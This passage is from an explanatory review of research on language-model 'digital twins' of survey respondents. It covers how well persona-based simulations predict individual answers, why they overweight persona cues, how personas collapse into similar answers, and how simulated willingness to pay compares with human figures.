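Suppose people rate their enjoyment of train travel from 0 to 100 and the item mean is 60. Someone who likes reading on trains answers 85, and a month later 81, which are 25 and 21 points above the mean. Suppose the lasting part is 23 points and the 2-point differences from it are noise. If this person answers 5 points above average on questions of all kinds, then 5 of the 23 points are person signal. The other 18 are person-by-item signal, which reflects a liking for trains in particular.

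One answer cannot separate the lasting part from the noise, but Twin-2K-500 put some questions to the same people twice, typically about four weeks apart. Only the lasting parts carry over from one occasion to the other. The correlation between the two sets of deviations therefore equals the share of their variance that is stable:

stable share = (variance of person signal + variance of person-by-item signal) / variance of all deviations

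Across 49 questions it was 61.2 percent, of which the person signal made up 6.4 points and the person-by-item signal 54.8. People in these data differ mostly in how they respond to particular questions, not in a general habit of answering high or low.

Ahn and colleagues scored the twins by subtracting the human mean for each item from both the real and the simulated answers, correlating the remainders, and squaring the correlation. Perfect predictions would give this de-meaned R² a value of 100 percent, but noise limits even the best possible predictor of the Twin-2K-500 answers to 61.2 percent. They applied the score to the original researchers' simulators on four public datasets: Twin-2K-500, the mega-study, the American National Election Studies (with GPT-3 simulations by Argyle and colleagues), and SocSci210, a collection of 210 social-science experiments. The SocSci210 simulator was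 an open model that other researchers had fine-tuned on 170 of the experiments, and it was scored on the remaining 40.

| Dataset | Simulator's accuracy | Accuracy of the item mean | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| American National Election Studies | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

(The accuracy measures differ between datasets, so the first two columns are comparable only within a row.)

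The item mean was more accurate than the simulator in all four. It is not a practical substitute, because calculating it requires real answers to the question, and a researcher who has those might not need a simulation. A simulator that is less accurate than the item mean may still have learned something about individuals, but its accuracy is not evidence that it has.

The twins did capture a little about the individuals they copied. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the mega-study's simulated answers to other participants 10,000 times, de-meaned R² never exceeded 0.04 percent, compared with 4.4 percent for the correct pairing. The election study's higher figure comes mainly from two of its four questions, on party and ideology, where the score was around 20 percent. On patriotism it was 0.05 percent. Party and ideology predict each other well, so this success resembles GPT-3's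 at predicting the votes of people whose party it knew.

In the Twin-2K-500 data, the twins recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. Participants' own earlier answers to the same questions, which the twins never saw, recovered 58 percent of the person-by-item signal. The earlier answers did not recover all of it because they contain noise too. People's individual reactions were therefore fairly predictable a month ahead from their earlier answers to the same questions.

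The figures also allow a rough version of the test for excessive retreat towards the typical answer, which asks how far real people deviate for each point by which their twins deviate:

slope = correlation of deviations × (spread of human answers / spread of twins' answers)

Measuring each twin against the average twin is better here because it removes any general tendency to answer too high. The resulting de-meaned R² in the mega-study is 5.7 percent, a correlation of about 0.24. On the median question, the twins' answers spread 0.63 times as widely as people's. Dividing 0.24 by 0.63 gives a slope of roughly 0.4, so when a twin is 1 point above the average twin, the person it copies tends to be only about 0.4 points above the average person.

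The twins therefore vary too little to stand in for a sample of real answers, but they deviate too much to be best guesses about individuals. The calculation is rough because it combines a figure for all questions with one for the median question, but the slope would have to more than double to reach 1. This result counts against the idea that the twins mainly underuse their records. Much of the variation between twins apparently comes from misusing details that should have influenced the answers less or differently. The European Social Survey study found similar overreaction.

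### Richer personas, other models and fine-tuning

Richer personas improve predictions, but only slightly compared with how much the model still misses. In the mega-study, with GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero, de-meaned R² was 0.1 percent with no personal facts, 2.2 percent with demographics and 4.4 percent with the full record. A summary that turned hundreds of answers into trait scores reached 2.5 percent, but recovered slightly less of the person-by-item signal than demographics alone. At the default temperature, the summary did better than the full record, with 3.7 percent compared with 3.1 percent.

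Sampling answers at random lowers any score that compares individuals, so comparing GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek, which answered at their default temperatures, with GPT-4.1 at temperature zero would be unfair. At its default temperature, GPT-4.1 scored 3.1 percent with the full record, and the other three models scored 2.2, 2.8 and 3.4 percent. Changing the model made little difference in either comparison. For Twin-2K-500, other prompts, output formats and models gave scores between 3.9 and 6.2 percent.

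Fine-tuning made the simulations worse in the two cases where Ahn and colleagues could compare a model before and after. In the first, Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier Twin-2K-500 answers and then tested it on the mega-study. The spread of its answers rose from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, but the person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percent of the variance in deviations, so the added variety was largely unrelated to how the participants actually differed. The typical gap between simulated and human item means also grew from 9 to 20 points on a 100-point scale. In the second case, on Twin-2K-500, the signal recovered by a smaller model fell from 5.7 to 0.5 percent after fine-tuning on 500 personas.

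Two failures do not rule out fine-tuning in general. Peng and colleagues noticed that their fine-tuned model followed instructions less well, and Toubia and colleagues described their fine-tuning as light. SocSci210 points to a more general difficulty, because what one version of its model learned about how people differ did not carry over to new experiments. That version had a de-meaned R² of 7.6 percent on the experiments it had trained on and 0.7 percent on new ones. GPT-4o-mini, with no such training, scored 1.8 percent on the new experiments.

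The results also vary sharply with the subject of the question. On the ten Twin-2K-500 questions that asked whether participants supported particular policies, the twins recovered person-by-item signal equal to 13.4 percent of the variance in deviations, about a quarter of the available signal. On the 29 questions unrelated to these policies, they recovered 0.4 percent, although almost as much signal was available as on the policy questions. On another ten questions, which asked how much of the public supported each policy, they recovered 1.5 percent.

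A natural explanation is that the personas included party and ideology, which predict a person's views on policy well but predict little about, for example, how they respond to an experiment on judgement. In that case, the prompt lacked the relevant preferences for most questions. Alternatively, the model may have learned from its training text how party relates to policy views, but not which recorded facts relate to the other answers. The comparison does not show which explanation is correct.

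### What the records could have told the model

Ahn and colleagues used ridge regression, a conventional statistical method, to find out how much information the records held. Ridge regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of many facts, with a penalty that keeps the weights small unless the data support larger ones. For each question, they fitted the regression to four-fifths of the participants to find which recorded facts went with above-average answers. They then used it to predict how far the remaining fifth's answers deviated from the average.

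| De-meaned R² from the same records | Language model | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| Mega-study | 4.4% | 9.0% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 5.3% | 15.4% |

The regression got two to three times as much predictive information from the records as the language model did, so at least some of what the twins missed was in their prompts. But the regression was also fitted to other people's answers to the question it was predicting, which the model didn't have, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to use information in the prompts.

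Suppose a persona says that someone reads every evening, owns two cars and scores high on openness to experience. A regression fitted to a thousand other travellers' choices can show that readers take the train, even if nobody would have expected it. The language model has only general knowledge to indicate which of the three facts matters. It may overlook the reading, or take it into account but give more weight to the two cars. In either case it wrongly predicts the car, and its score falls. The ridge result therefore shows that the persona contained usable information, but not whether the model failed to use it, misused it, or made a sensible guess without the data it needed to do better.

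Peng and colleagues made a similar comparison with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, and varied how many participants it was trained on. With the same full records, XGBoost needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation, but only about 75 to match their accuracy. A language model that has seen no answers to a new question can therefore replace a modest study of real people, at least for ranking people.

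The comparison also suggests that these records limit how well any model could do. Even after learning from 650 participants, XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29, which corresponds to about 8 percent of the variance, close to the 9 percent from ridge regression. If about 61 percent of the variance in the mega-study is stable, as in Twin-2K-500, then two quite different methods found only a small part of it in more than 500 answers per person. A better method might find more. But the evidence so far suggests that most of the individual signal in the mega-study was missing from the personas, and that less of the shortfall came from models failing to use or misusing the information they had.

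### Closer questions and newer models

If missing information is the main obstacle, twins should do better when the new questions are closer to what the records contain. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run for 41 years and covers work, family, consumption and time use. They tested three open-weight models on 183 questions held back from the same survey. The best accuracy was 78.8 percent, not far above the mega-study's, but the best correlation across people was 0.59, about three times the mega-study's.

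The overlap in subject probably explains the accuracy, since the models were not especially strong. Someone's answers about a job reveal a lot about that person's income and working hours. But some of the accuracy did not come from personal data. Ahn and colleagues point out that, in the study, a model with no persona got many questions right by giving the most common answer. Kinzinger and Hartmann also found that, when the prompt contained everything available, a plain record of past questions and answers worked better than a written summary of the person. Adding more questions had diminishing benefits after the three most informative quarters of them were included. Having the model reason before answering improved the ordering of people but not accuracy.

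Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave GPT-4 and three open models people's Facebook posts and had the models answer a 60-question personality test as the person who wrote the posts. They then compared the resulting trait scores with the person's real scores. Models given the posts were not consistently more accurate than models given no text, and longer extracts did not reliably reduce the error. The models were most accurate for people near the middle of each trait. For people with very high or very low scores, the models often gave scores close to the middle, or were accurate at one end of the trait and inaccurate at the other.

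A second test replaced the posts in the prompt with the person's actual trait scores. GPT-4 then gave fairly consistent answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. It could evidently answer a questionnaire to match a trait once the prompt stated it, so when it was given posts, either it failed to infer the trait from them or they did not reveal it. These models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may be better at inferring traits from posts.

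The best evidence from a matched test of a much newer model comes from Park and colleagues, who have rerun their study with Claude Opus 5.5 and added the baseline that the first version lacked.

| Information about the person | Share of survey answers that match |
|---|---|
| None: the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
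| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Even with this model, demographic facts hardly improved on a guess that ignored the person. The interview and survey together closed two-thirds of the gap between that guess and people's own consistency. They also reversed the mega-study's findings on individuation. Simulations given demographic facts agreed with a featureless simulation 75 percent of the time and with the real person 61 percent of the time. Simulations given the interview and survey answers agreed with the featureless simulation 64 percent of the time and with the real person 73 percent of the time.

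Deleting a random 80 percent of each interview lowered the share of matching answers only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent, so the amount of text was not the main factor. The researchers estimate that the interviews stated the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about another four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. The simulations with survey answers also included the person's answers to other questions from the same survey, which helped most with attitudes.

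Conventional methods still did slightly better on comparable records. Decision trees trained on other participants' answers to each question matched 72.6 percent of answers, compared with 69.3 percent for Opus 5.5 with survey answers alone. Opus 5.5 saw nobody's answers to the target questions, but its gain over the 59.3 percent baseline was still about three-quarters as large as the trees'. A smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose from 69.0 to 75.2 percent, overtaking the trees, after researchers fine-tuned it on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers. Fine-tuning with demographics alone reached only 62.2 percent. Fine-tuning failed in the mega-study but worked here probably because the training data here included the test questions.

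Three of the authors founded Simile, the company that sells such simulations, and a fourth holds shares in it, though the data collection came before the company. The research team also added the combined simulations and the fine-tuned models after preregistering the study. The gain over the most common answer is large enough that these choices are unlikely to explain the whole result.

The same participants and model showed no such gain in the economic games, where people decided how much money to share, entrust or contribute. With choices rescaled from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.28 when predicting the sample mean for everyone, 0.27 for demographic simulations, and 0.29 for simulations given the interview and survey answers. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21, so there was room for improvement. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview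 may reveal a person's values without showing how those values affect behaviour when money is at stake. The simulations also tended to favour the choices that earned the most, even with a richer persona.

It is harder to say whether a newer model would do better on the mega-study, because Opus 5.5 answered different questions from GPT-4.1 and had more relevant records. Its failure in the games suggests that the questions matter a great deal. Running Opus 5.5 on the mega-study's public data would show how much of the improvement comes from the model.

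## Which details of a personal description sway the answer

The digital twins in the mega-study seemed to go wrong more by reacting too strongly, or in the wrong direction, to some details in their records than by ignoring the records. Comparing whole answers can't identify those details, so researchers have to estimate how much each detail in a persona changes the simulated answer and compare this with how much the same detail reveals about real people.

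This means comparing a cue's utilisation with its validity. Both terms, introduced earlier, come from Egon Brunswik's lens model, which psychologists have long used to study how people judge things they can't observe directly, such as a stranger's honesty. In a simulation, the language model is the judge, the persona supplies the cues, and the person's real answer is the truth.

### Fourteen thousand matched respondents

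Konrad Suchecki and Laurent Florès took this approach in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They drew 500 people from each of 28 countries in the European Social Survey and built a persona from each person's answers. The persona listed the person's country, nine facts about circumstances such as age, education and health, and 21 personal values, such as how important the person finds following rules or caring for nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions as each person, on subjects including trust, immigration, climate change and religion. The models received each question separately, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

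For each question, the researchers used ridge regression to predict the answers from the 31 facts, once for the people and once for each model. They expressed the results on a common scale:

variance due to the persona = R² × (variance of simulated answers / variance of human answers)

R² is the share of a group's own variance that the regression predicts, measured on respondents left out of the fitting.

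| Average over 15 questions | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |
| Variance of answers (people = 1) | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Variance due to the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance left over | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |

The earlier ratios of 3.2 and 2.4 come from the third row. Suchecki and Florès call this excess influence of the persona over-determination. When asked whether most people can be trusted, Gemini gave answers that varied more between personas than real people's answers varied in total.

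Chance variation in people's answers lowers the human R², so it could in principle produce the gap. To produce the whole gap by itself, it would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variance in a typical human answer, but in Twin-2K-500 it made up about 39 percent.

When the regression let each fact add a fixed amount, the same for everybody, it predicted 68 percent of the variance in Gemini's answers and 72 percent in GPT-5-mini's. Letting each fact's effect depend on the others raised these figures only to 74 and 77 percent. Most of the variation between simulated people therefore comes from generic factors, which have nearly the same weight for everyone. Fixed weights also account for most of the predictable variation between real people, but the predictable part is only a fifth of the total.

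Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found over-determination in simulations of two other surveys, one of American attitudes and one of values in 63 countries. They tested four models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to Claude Sonnet 4.6, with personas made of demographic facts, including political views in the American survey. Political leaning explains about 1.5 percent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but it explained up to 67 percent in the simulations. With samples of about 100 simulated people per question, chance can inflate that figure, but only by a few points. The more capable models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one.

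These exaggerations could mislead a company that uses simulated customers to choose which group to target. The simulated gaps between groups were two to four times too large, and in at least half of the cases Chen and colleagues tested, the simulation pointed to the wrong group. No model predicted individuals' answers better than the best predictor fitted to real answers. On the international survey, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than a table of the usual answer for each demographic profile.

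### How many ways simulated people differ

Simulated answers to different questions also depend on one another more than real answers do. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio, which turns the correlations among the 15 questions into an effective number of dimensions:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The λs are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, and each measures how much of the variation lies along one independent direction. The ratio is 15 if the answers are all unrelated and 1 if they all rise and fall together. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini, so the models' answers varied along about five dimensions, compared with nearly ten for people's.

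Noise probably accounts for much of this difference, because random variation in people's answers raises the ratio by weakening the correlations between questions. Suchecki and Florès did not correct for this, but a rough correction is possible. For 15 questions, the ratio equals 225 / (15 + S), where S is the sum of the squared correlations between different questions, with each pair counted twice. If 61 percent of the variance in each human answer is stable, as in Twin-2K-500, dividing each observed correlation by 0.61 gives the true one, and the ratio for people falls to about 6. GPT-5-mini's ratio falls to about 4 after a similar correction for its variation between runs, while Gemini's stays near 5 because it ran at temperature zero. With these corrections, people would still differ in more ways than their simulations, but not twice as many.

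### Cues that resemble the question

Finding out which facts matter most is harder, because facts about a person are often correlated. Older people, for example, tend to have had less schooling, so a regression could attribute the same effect to either age or schooling. Suchecki and Florès therefore used a Shapley decomposition, adding the facts to the regression in many random orders and scoring each fact by the average improvement in prediction it brought.

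Personal values accounted for 37 percent of the predictable part of people's answers, 53 percent of Gemini's and 70 percent of GPT-5-mini's. Country accounted for 32, 14 and 9 percent, respectively. For each of five questions, the next table shows the personal value closest in meaning to the question. The percentage is that value's share of the predictable part, and the number in brackets is its absolute contribution, on a scale where the total variance of human answers is 1.

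| Question | Closest value in the persona | People | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal responsibility for climate change | Caring for nature | 24.9% (0.054) | 53.5% (0.251) | 62.4% (0.402) |
| Government should reduce income differences | Equal treatment | 14.1% (0.013) | 47.6% (0.175) | 67.0% (0.230) |
| Children should learn obedience | Following rules | 10.4% (0.024) | 39.1% (0.477) | 67.3% (0.818) |
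| Worry about climate change | Caring for nature | 47.5% (0.079) | 47.6% (0.138) | 69.8% (0.253) |
| How religious the person is | Following traditions | 40.6% (0.108) | 20.1% (0.141) | 31.1% (0.185) |

The first three rows are clear cases of semantic anchoring, because country best predicted people's answers but both models relied mainly on the matching value. In the last two rows, the matching value is important for people too. Caring for nature is also their strongest cue on climate worry, and on religion, following traditions has a larger share for people than for either model. A value that resembles the question is often a valid cue, and in such cases the models are mainly wrong about how far answers should move with it. Even on religion, both models' answers moved more with the matching value than people's did.

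The models relied on about as many cues as people did, but they relied on different ones and gave them too much weight. The leading cue accounted for 36 percent of the predictable part of people's answers, 34 percent of Gemini's and 36 percent of GPT-5-mini's. The top three cues together made up a slightly larger share for people than for either model. The phrase "a few obvious considerations" therefore describes these simulations badly.

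The prompt always gave the details in the same order, with the values last, just before the question. This may have increased the weight of values as a group. It does not explain why the value closest in meaning to the question so often had the most influence of the 21, since equal treatment, for example, was near the top of the list. All the prompts were in English, which may have made country less influential than it would be in a respondent's own language.

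### Withholding the strongest cues

A decomposition shows which facts are associated with the answers, but not what the answers would be without those facts. Suchecki and Florès therefore removed the three leading facts for each question from 1,000 personas and ran GPT-5-mini again. In one version they deleted the lines, and in another they replaced the values with "not recorded". The two versions gave similar results, so the shorter prompt was not the main cause of those results.

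Removing the facts that the decomposition had picked out cut the variance due to the persona by about half, from 0.427 to 0.230 when their lines were deleted and to 0.219 when they were labelled "not recorded". About 53 percent of answers changed, compared with about 30 percent when the same prompt is run twice. The model therefore did depend on those facts.

When the researchers withheld only the leading cue in an earlier run, the second-ranked cue became the strongest in 13 of 15 questions. They regard this as the most direct evidence that the model substitutes one cue for another, but a rule with fixed weights would give the same result, because removing the strongest cue leaves the second as the strongest. The 28 facts that remained after three were removed provide better evidence. They accounted for 0.184 of the variance when the model saw the full persona and 0.230 when it saw only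 those 28. The model had put more weight on them, but this made up for only about a fifth of what it had lost.

The effect of the replacement varied widely by question. Without the facts about income, health and main activity, the persona-driven variation in simulated life satisfaction fell by about 90 percent, and most personas gave the same answer. On whether to admit immigrants of a different ethnic group, this variation grew by about a quarter, and a taste for new experiences became the main cue.

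On average, the share of the most common answer rose from 45 to 55 percent. This is reasonable if the model is making a best guess about each person, but not if its answers are meant to simulate a sample, because real people's answers do not become more alike when a researcher knows less about them.

### Too much persona, too little person

The models overuse the persona, yet their answers match those of the real individuals only weakly. The correlation between simulated and real answers, calculated across people for each question, averaged only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Both findings can hold because over-determination is about how far the simulated answer moves when the persona changes, while individual fidelity depends on whether it moves in the same direction as the real person's answer.

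The link becomes clearer with a third quantity, the expected answer, which is the average answer of real people with the same 31 facts. Suchecki and Florès estimated it by regression. Whatever sets a person apart from others with the same profile is, by definition, absent from the prompt, so a model can match the person only through the expected answer. To a good approximation,

correlation with the person = (correlation of the simulated with the expected answer) × (correlation of the expected answer with the person's)

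This gives 0.59 × 0.44 ≈ 0.26 for Gemini and 0.55 × 0.44 ≈ 0.24 for GPT-5-mini, both close to the measured values. The formula does not include the size of the model's reactions. If a model doubled every difference between personas, the persona would account for four times as much variance, but the correlation with real people would stay the same.

The second factor limits every simulator that works from these personas. Even perfect use of the 31 facts would give a correlation of about 0.44, because the remaining variation in people's answers came from chance or from things the persona left out. The first factor reflects how well the model used the facts. A regression could predict about 19 percent of the variance between people from these personas, and the models captured 7 or 8 percent. The 81 percent that could not be predicted is the larger problem, but the models also missed more than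 half of what could be. As in the mega-study, the regression had the advantage of other people's answers to the same questions.

By the slope test used earlier for the mega-study, a simulated person 1 point above the simulated average corresponds to a real person only about 0.3 points above the real one, so the lost part did not come from predictions that stay too close to the average. The reported figures also imply that about half of Gemini's persona-driven variation, and rather less of GPT-5-mini's, follows the differences that the facts predict among real people. The rest has no counterpart in the human pattern.

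Running the same prompt several times does not recover the differences between individuals either. GPT-5-mini answered each question three times for 1,000 personas, and two answers to the same prompt agreed 70.5 percent of the time. The variance between runs was 0.098, or 12 percent of the 0.808 variance among people that the persona does not explain. A higher temperature might increase the variance between runs, but the added variation would be random, while much of the difference between real people with the same profile is stable.

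Both models in this study were small and inexpensive, and stronger models may weight the details of a description better. Florès founded a company that offers synthetic samples, though the results do little to support that business.

### Which facts are worth including

If some cues are far more valid than others, the choice of facts should matter more than their number. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, measured how much each fact reveals about an answer by

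predictive gain = I(a; Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer Y before any facts about the person are known, and I(a; Y) is the amount by which knowing fact *a* reduces it. In surveys on party preference, immigration and religion, with 76 to 200 facts per person, the most informative fifth of the facts accounted for about half of the total reduction, and the least informative half accounted for 15 to 22 percent. A random half of the facts captured less than half of the total, whereas a half chosen to favour informative facts captured about 80 to 86 percent.

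These figures show how well each fact predicts answers in human data, but not which facts the models used. Adding up the figures for single facts also counts overlapping information more than once. Tests with language models give more direct evidence. As Wang and colleagues added facts to the personas, the models' accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. For party preference and immigration, accuracy depended more closely on how much information the facts contained than on how many there were, but this was not the case for religion.

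Giving the models more facts about a person sometimes made their predictions worse. In the immigration task, raising the share of available facts from 50 to 62.5 percent lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a large Qwen model, and DeepSeek's fell by an eighth. In about a quarter of the steps, fidelity to individuals and fidelity to the group as a whole moved in opposite directions. For example, when the Qwen model received more facts about each person's background, it matched more individuals' views on immigration, but it overpredicted the answer "quite good" by 13 percentage points, up from 4.

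*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using existing survey data on the same or a similar question to choose which facts to include in a persona. It also offers a first indication that persona facts may relate to answers in models much as they do in people. This is compatible with over-determination, since a model may get the direction of a relation right but its strength wrong.

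### Recovering weights from time use

The studies so far concern opinions. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *XChoice*, looked at how people divide a day, where more time for one activity leaves less for the others. They used the records of 4,307 people in the American Time Use Survey and assumed that person *i* chooses the minutes h*ᵢⱼ* for each activity *j* so as to maximise

U*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* (θ*ⱼ* · X*ᵢ*) × ln(h*ᵢⱼ*), with Σ*ⱼ* h*ᵢⱼ* = 1,440

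The activities are work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and everything else. X*ᵢ* lists the person's characteristics, such as age, earnings and race, and θ*ⱼ* lists the weight of each characteristic for activity *j*. Multiplying each characteristic by its weight and adding the results gives the value of the activity to this person. Because of the logarithm, each extra minute of an activity adds less than the one before.

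At the best division of the day, an extra minute must be worth the same in every activity, so (θ*ⱼ* · X*ᵢ*) / h*ᵢⱼ* is equal for all of them. It follows that

h*ᵢⱼ* = 1,440 × (θ*ⱼ* · X*ᵢ*) / Σ*ₖ* (θ*ₖ* · X*ᵢ*)

For example, if the values of the four activities are 3, 3, 4 and 2, the person spends 360, 360, 480 and 240 minutes on them. Inverse optimisation works backwards from the minutes to find the weights that would make that division of time the best choice. Qi and colleagues did this separately for the real days and for the days that five models produced, then compared the weights.

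Claude 3.7 came closest to the human weights, with an average gap of 0.094. DeepSeek-V3 (0.126) and GPT-4o (0.128) followed, and Llama 3.3 (0.180) and Qwen 2.5 (0.189) were furthest away. All five models are old by late 2026. There is also reason for caution about the exact figures, because the researchers set all the weights for "everything else" to zero as a baseline. Under the printed formula, that would leave no time for these activities, so the description of the method must be incomplete.

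Age is the detail the models misused most clearly. It had almost no effect on work time in the human data (a weight of 0.009), but all five models assigned older people less work time, with weights from −0.092 to −0.353. The sample contained only people with recorded earnings, and the prompt stated each person's income. The models apparently applied a general assumption that older people work less to a group where it did not hold.

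Race mostly did not affect the models' answers in the way people's behaviour would suggest. Compared with White respondents, Black respondents spent more time on work, leisure and sleep relative to everything else, with weights of 0.216, 0.164 and 0.189. Most of the models' weights were much closer to zero, and all five were negative for leisure.

The effect of marriage was another large mismatch. Married people spent relatively more time on "everything else", but GPT-4o showed almost no such shift away from work or sleep. Qi and colleagues interpret this as a difference in the models' priorities. However, the prompt they print gives gender, age, race, education and income, but not marital status. If they used that prompt, the model could at best have guessed marital status from the other details.

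The prompt also told the model to maximise happiness on a typical day. The survey recorded what people did on one particular day, and at least a quarter of them did no work that day. Some of the sameness in the simulated schedules may therefore come from the instructions.

To correct the weights, the researchers searched a collection of academic articles for relevant passages and added these to the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation). Findings about groups can at best correct a group's weights, and in this test they did so unreliably. The researchers measured the result by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same pattern and −1 when they have opposite patterns. For marriage, GPT-4o improved from 0.28 to 0.74, but DeepSeek-V3 fell from 0.70 to −0.02. For Black respondents, both models improved slightly but stayed strongly negative, at −0.78 and −0.67.

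### Persona collapse

Even detailed personas may not produce a varied population. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer a 44-question personality test as 1,144 invented personas, each with 26 characteristics, and compared the answers with those of the 2,058 people in Twin-2K-500. They use the term "persona collapse" for when different personas give similar answers.

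One measure, coverage, is the share of real people who have at least one simulated person close to them in their pattern of answers. It ranged from 6 to 80 percent. Another measure estimates how many dimensions the answers vary in around each person. It was 14.4 for people and between 4.6 and 7.3 for seven of the eight models. The eighth, MiniMax-M2-Her, scored 22.3 but had the lowest coverage, so its answers varied in ways that people's do not. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 did little to close the gaps between simulated and real people, so it is doubtful that collections of billions of profiles will. Further training on role-play reduced coverage in both model families tested, from 47 to 16 percent in one.

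The models that followed the assigned personality traits most faithfully also exaggerated them most. In Qwen3-32B, the gap between personas with a high and a low level of a trait averaged 13.7 standard deviations. That is more than three times the gap of about 4 that would result from splitting people into the top and bottom thirds of a normally distributed trait. Xiao and colleagues note that psychologists already call a difference of 2 between groups huge, but that comparison is too harsh because these groups differ in the trait by design.

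According to the paper's introduction, models keep only the most stereotypically salient characteristics of a persona, but the results only partly support this. When the models introduced themselves in character, they mentioned gender in 89 percent of cases and country in 86 percent, but age in only 30 percent and social class in 23 percent. But across 131 moral scenarios, no single characteristic dominated in most of the models, and political ideology explained at most 0.5 percent of the variation in any of them. Without human answers to these scenarios for comparison, it is unclear whether the models ignored a relevant cue or politics matters just as little to people's judgements there.

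## Experiments that vary the options on offer

Market researchers usually change a product's price or features to see which version people choose, whereas the studies of persona details keep the question fixed and change the person. Researchers can use the market research method on a language model to estimate how much each attribute affects its choices, then compare those weights with human ones.

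### How choices become weights and prices

In a conjoint experiment, a researcher describes a product, a policy or a political candidate as a set of attributes, each with a few possible levels. A hotel room might have a city or a harbour view, and one of five prices. The researcher varies the levels independently and shows each participant a series of paired descriptions, and the participant picks one from each pair. The researcher can then work out how much a harbour view matters to participants from what they give up to get one, without asking them directly.

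The usual next step is to fit a logit model, which finds the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Willingness to pay for an attribute is the rise in price that would cancel out its benefit:

willingness to pay = −(weight of the attribute) / (weight of price)

Suppose a harbour view adds 0.9 to a room's utility and each extra dollar in price lowers it by 0.002. The view is then worth 0.9 / 0.002, or 450 dollars. The value of travel time is the willingness to pay for time saved.

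Dividing an attribute's weight by the price weight to get willingness to pay cancels out anything that multiplies all the weights equally. Typicality bias could have this effect, since raising a logit model's probabilities to the power γ multiplies every weight by γ. A simulator can therefore give its most likely answer far too often and still have the right willingness to pay. If its willingness to pay is wrong, it trades off attributes differently from people.

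### A harbour view or a club lounge

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had three models choose between the rooms in 240 pairs of hotel rooms. The room attributes and the human figures came from a 2015 study of guests' preferences at a Hong Kong hotel. The prompt made the model an assistant choosing for a user, and at first included no information about the user. Each pair appeared twice, once in each order. The table shows willingness to pay in Hong Kong dollars per night, averaged over the two orders.

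| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 352 | 240 | 252 | 771 |
| Each floor higher | 18 | 7 | 11 | 22 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,701 | 1,411 | 787 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 421 | 258 | 161 | 226 |
| Smartphone for guests | 1,273 | 378 | 159 | 164 |
| Refundable booking | 1,425 | 730 | 421 | 122 |

All three models would pay far more than people for club access and a refundable booking, so price does not always dominate their choices. People valued the view most, and valued a refundable booking less than every other feature except an extra floor. All three models ranked club access first and a refundable booking second. This fits the theory that models lean towards reasons that are easy to defend, since a refund is easier to justify than a preference for a harbour view.

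But some of the gap comes from wording. The prompt explained that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant, but described the view in only two words. Without the explanation, willingness to pay for the club fell by about half in all three models, which would bring Gemini close to the human figure. When Reusens and colleagues added sunsets over the water and famous people's boats to the description of the harbour view, the view's value roughly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two, which would put those two above the human figure. The longer text also described a better view, so part of that rise is reasonable. But a company that tests products on simulated customers could easily conclude that a feature is popular when it is only well described.

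The human figures are only a rough guide, because they come from one hotel's guests a decade earlier and the prompt did not ask the models to imitate those guests. Smaller models gave no usable figures, because they often picked whichever room came first or made choices that implied a preference for higher prices. Kinzinger and Hartmann mention a similar result from 2023, in which an off-the-shelf GPT model's willingness to pay often had the wrong sign.

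Reusens and colleagues then added personas, including a student who wanted to travel the world "as budget-friendly as possible". For this student, Gemini chose the cheaper room in every pair, and GPT-4o and Llama did so in more than 95 percent of pairs. In the human study, leisure travellers would pay only about 6 percent less than guests in general for the view or the club. The comparison is imperfect because most leisure travellers are not poor students. A person who took the prompt literally would also pick the cheaper room. Even so, few students would refuse a refundable booking that costs slightly more, and a simulator that always picks the cheaper room gives every frugal traveller the same answer.

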